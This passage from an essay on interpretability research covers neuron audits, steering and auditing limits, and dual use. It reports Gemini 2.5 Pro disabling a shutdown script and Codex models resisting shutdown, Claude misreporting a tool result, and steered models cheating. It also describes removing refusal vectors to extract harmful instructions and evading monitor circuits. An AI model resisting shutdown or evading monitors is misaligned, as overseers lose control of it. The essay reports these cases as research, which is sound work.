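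In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with about 32 billion parameters, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata estimated that about 90 per cent of these had one main job and 7 per cent had two related jobs. Another 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained.

He also argues that size can make a network easier to understand. Larger models have more specialised neurons, and each good explanation limits what the neighbouring ones could be, as in a crossword. Understanding a whole network may therefore be easier than searching it for something as vague as "deception".

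Reactions ranged from celebration to indifference. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that Nanda called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thought it defined a single meaning too loosely, and several of its example neurons still looked to him as if they had more than one meaning. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, thought the work was important but warned against comparing the 90 per cent with the 1.7 per cent of neurons that Cammarata had interpreted in 2023. He also saw no sign that it would soon solve interpretability, let alone alignment.

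Nanda's worry about neurons that do something different in combination is especially relevant to safety. GPT-2 XL, a small model by current standards, has 307,200 neurons, according to Hindustan Times. That makes about 47 billion pairs:

*307,200 × 307,199 ÷ 2 ≈ 47,000,000,000*

Most of those pairs probably don't interact in any important way, but researchers can't tell which ones do from a list of what each neuron means. The list tells them what the network represents, but to predict its behaviour in a new situation they would usually need to know something about its algorithm. The unusual cases may also lie in the "small related offshoots" that Cammarata allows many neurons to have.

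Still, his results weaken part of Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument. The work on Chinchilla took months because people did it largely by hand, but Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run the experiments and write the descriptions. So the labour needed to describe a large model's components is no longer a good reason to think they can't be described.

### Are simple methods the right comparison?

Prompting has beaten most interpretable controls in direct comparisons, and simple methods can also do well at explaining behaviour. The DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted shutdown. The model was solving maths problems on a computer and learned that it would be shut down if it asked for the next problem. In some runs it disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt included "please let us shut you down".

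This looked like a drive for self-preservation, but the model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When the team stated in the prompt that the shutdown came first, the model always complied, so they didn't need to look inside it. Other researchers later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction, which means confusion may not explain the resistance in every model.

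*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to comparisons with methods like these. It argues that studying a model's internals takes more work than prompting it, so a research programme that has to beat prompting will keep whichever methods do so, whether or not they produce understanding. A commenter on DeepMind's essay similarly argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be useful, and that a rule favouring useful results within ten years might have steered them away from that work. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from modest improvements.

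*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* concedes that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, but recommends shifting the balance away from it because many researchers already prefer such work. It also says that a proxy task can test understanding, for instance by requiring a prediction of what an intervention will do. This answers much of the objection, since a correct and surprising prediction is evidence of understanding even if it has no immediate use.

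The right comparison depends on what researchers say their method is for. If they want a chatbot to refuse more often, the best choice is the effective method that uses the fewest resources, whether or not it explains the mechanism. A method meant to find problems nobody suspected should be compared with other ways of searching, such as reading transcripts or using another model to question the one being studied. DeepMind's team rates autoencoders much more highly for this kind of discovery than for tasks where researchers already know what they're looking for.

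### Uses that need a lever and uses that don't

Hyperdimensional describes a future in which interpretability is solved and developers can simply switch off the parts of a model that cheat or deceive, and can monitor models with something like a continuous brain scan. Only switching parts off requires a lever, meaning a change to the model's internals that reliably alters its behaviour as intended.

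| Use | What developers need | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Editing | A lasting change to the parameters with few off-target effects | The edit spreads, fades or leaves the old knowledge recoverable |
| Steering | A change to activations that works on new inputs | Some inputs move the wrong way, or other behaviour changes |
| Auditing | Signs that distinguish faulty models from sound ones | Missed faults and false alarms |
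| Detecting hidden aims | A sign of the aim that appears even when the model behaves well | The sign is absent, or the model can suppress it |
| Explaining a failure | The cause of the behaviour on the inputs in question | The explanation is wrong, or simpler methods give it too |

If researchers understand a mechanism but can't use it to change the model's behavior, editing and steering have failed, but an audit can still succeed. A developer who learns that a model has a hidden aim can retrain it, restrict access to it or decide not to release it, and none of these requires changing the activations that revealed the aim. Similarly, in Amodei's comparison with medicine, a scan finds the disease and a drug treats it.

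When Claude falsely reported a tool's answer as 491 instead of 492, Anthropic's attribution graph helped diagnose the error but didn't provide a way to control the behavior. Sometimes people need the explanation for its own sake. Amodei points out that the law requires lenders to be able to explain mortgage decisions, which keeps them from using opaque models.

Being able to change a component still helps researchers check an explanation, since a component that makes no difference when changed may not be a cause. For this check, the change only needs to have an effect under controlled conditions. Editing and steering must also leave unrelated behavior unchanged and work on new inputs, so an intervention that is far too crude to use in a product may be good enough to confirm a diagnosis.

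Amodei describes an exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model and several others tried to find it. Some of the teams that succeeded used interpretability tools. The DeepMind team admires the work but notes that the investigators had the model's training data, which included some openly suspicious documents, so some solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search. Barez and colleagues report that current interpretability tools gave AI agents no clear advantage in auditing other models.

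A clean audit may mean little if it covered only part of the model. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30 per cent of a model's computations and reports finding no deception circuit. Suppose there was a 10 per cent chance that the model had such a circuit, that it was equally likely to be anywhere, and that the team would have recognised it. The chance that the model has one after the clean result is:

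*(0.10 × 0.70) ÷ (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90) ≈ 0.07*

So the audit lowers the risk only from 10 to about 7 per cent. If it had covered 90 per cent of the computations, the risk would have fallen to about 1 per cent. But nobody knows how to measure this coverage well, and a capable model might learn to spread a computation across many components, where an audit is more likely to miss it.

### A steered model may only look better

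Developers normally judge steering by its effect on a test score, which can improve for the wrong reason. Suppose that steering a model towards honesty cuts the number of answers that an evaluator marks as dishonest from 20 in 100 to 5. The model may be lying less, or it may be lying in ways the evaluator doesn't recognise, and the score would be the same either way. When Anthropic's researchers steered Claude towards "desperate", for example, it cheated more, though its reasoning sometimes looked calm.

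Steering can also make a model look worse than it is. When Anthropic subtracted the vector for recognising tests, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more often. DeepMind's team points out that such a vector could contain concepts related to misbehaviour, so that subtracting it would cause the problem it seemed to reveal. The team doesn't think this happened with Sonnet 4.5, but says researchers should check for it.

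Even steering that works in tests may later stop working without anyone noticing because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a vector that no longer has any effect doesn't produce an error message. Their example is a vector that reduces abusive language in a standard test but misses new slang or other languages. They recommend monitoring such tools in real use and adding a safeguard of a different kind. A second check is useful only if the steering doesn't directly change its result, which rules out a probe that reads the same direction the developer is steering along.

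### Knowing the mechanism doesn't settle the values

Suppose researchers understood exactly how a chatbot decides whether to refuse a request, and could make it as strict as they liked. If a user who claimed to be a nurse asked for the lethal dose of a common drug, the researchers could predict whether the chatbot would answer and could change the outcome, but they couldn't learn from the mechanism whether it should answer. That depends on how to weigh the needs of real nurses against the risk that the user is lying.

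Barez and colleagues make the same point about alignment in general. Interpretability can help developers verify and control what a model does, but it doesn't determine what the model should value. Developers currently specify those values by other means, such as training on people's judgements of which reply is better or on a written set of principles. Doctors seldom face this problem so directly, because they and their patients mostly agree on what counts as healthy.

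An explanation could still show that a model's aims differ from the ones its developers chose, as with the mouse that went to the corner instead of the cheese, but only after someone has decided what the model should aim for.

### What attackers could do with the same knowledge

Whoever controls a model can use the same methods to make it behave worse. Developers can use ROME to correct an error, and an attacker can use it to insert false information. Subtracting the vector that makes a model refuse more often makes it refuse less often, which is how Beaglehole and colleagues got instructions for robbing a bank.

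Attacks that use internal access mainly threaten open-weight models, since outsiders can't alter the activations of a model that a company runs on its own servers. But attackers can also use knowledge of a mechanism to find inputs that anyone could type. Barez and colleagues warn that attackers who know which circuit detects dangerous requests could write requests that don't activate it, and that publishing the features a monitor relies on could help people avoid triggering them. Yona and colleagues' second attack is also as useful to attackers as to defenders.

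Partial understanding may even favour attackers. An attacker needs an intervention to work only once, on one prompt, even if it damages the model's other abilities, whereas a defender needs it to work on unforeseen requests without making the model less useful to everyone else. Most of the interventions that researchers have found so far change the targeted behaviour more reliably than they generalise to new requests or leave other behaviour intact.

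Barez and colleagues nevertheless oppose restricting interpretability research, because open publication lets outsiders check results and find faults that would otherwise go unnoticed. They recommend that researchers who find a weakness in a deployed model work with its developer to fix it before publishing the details. They also recommend that developers test their safeguards against attackers who know exactly how the safeguards work.
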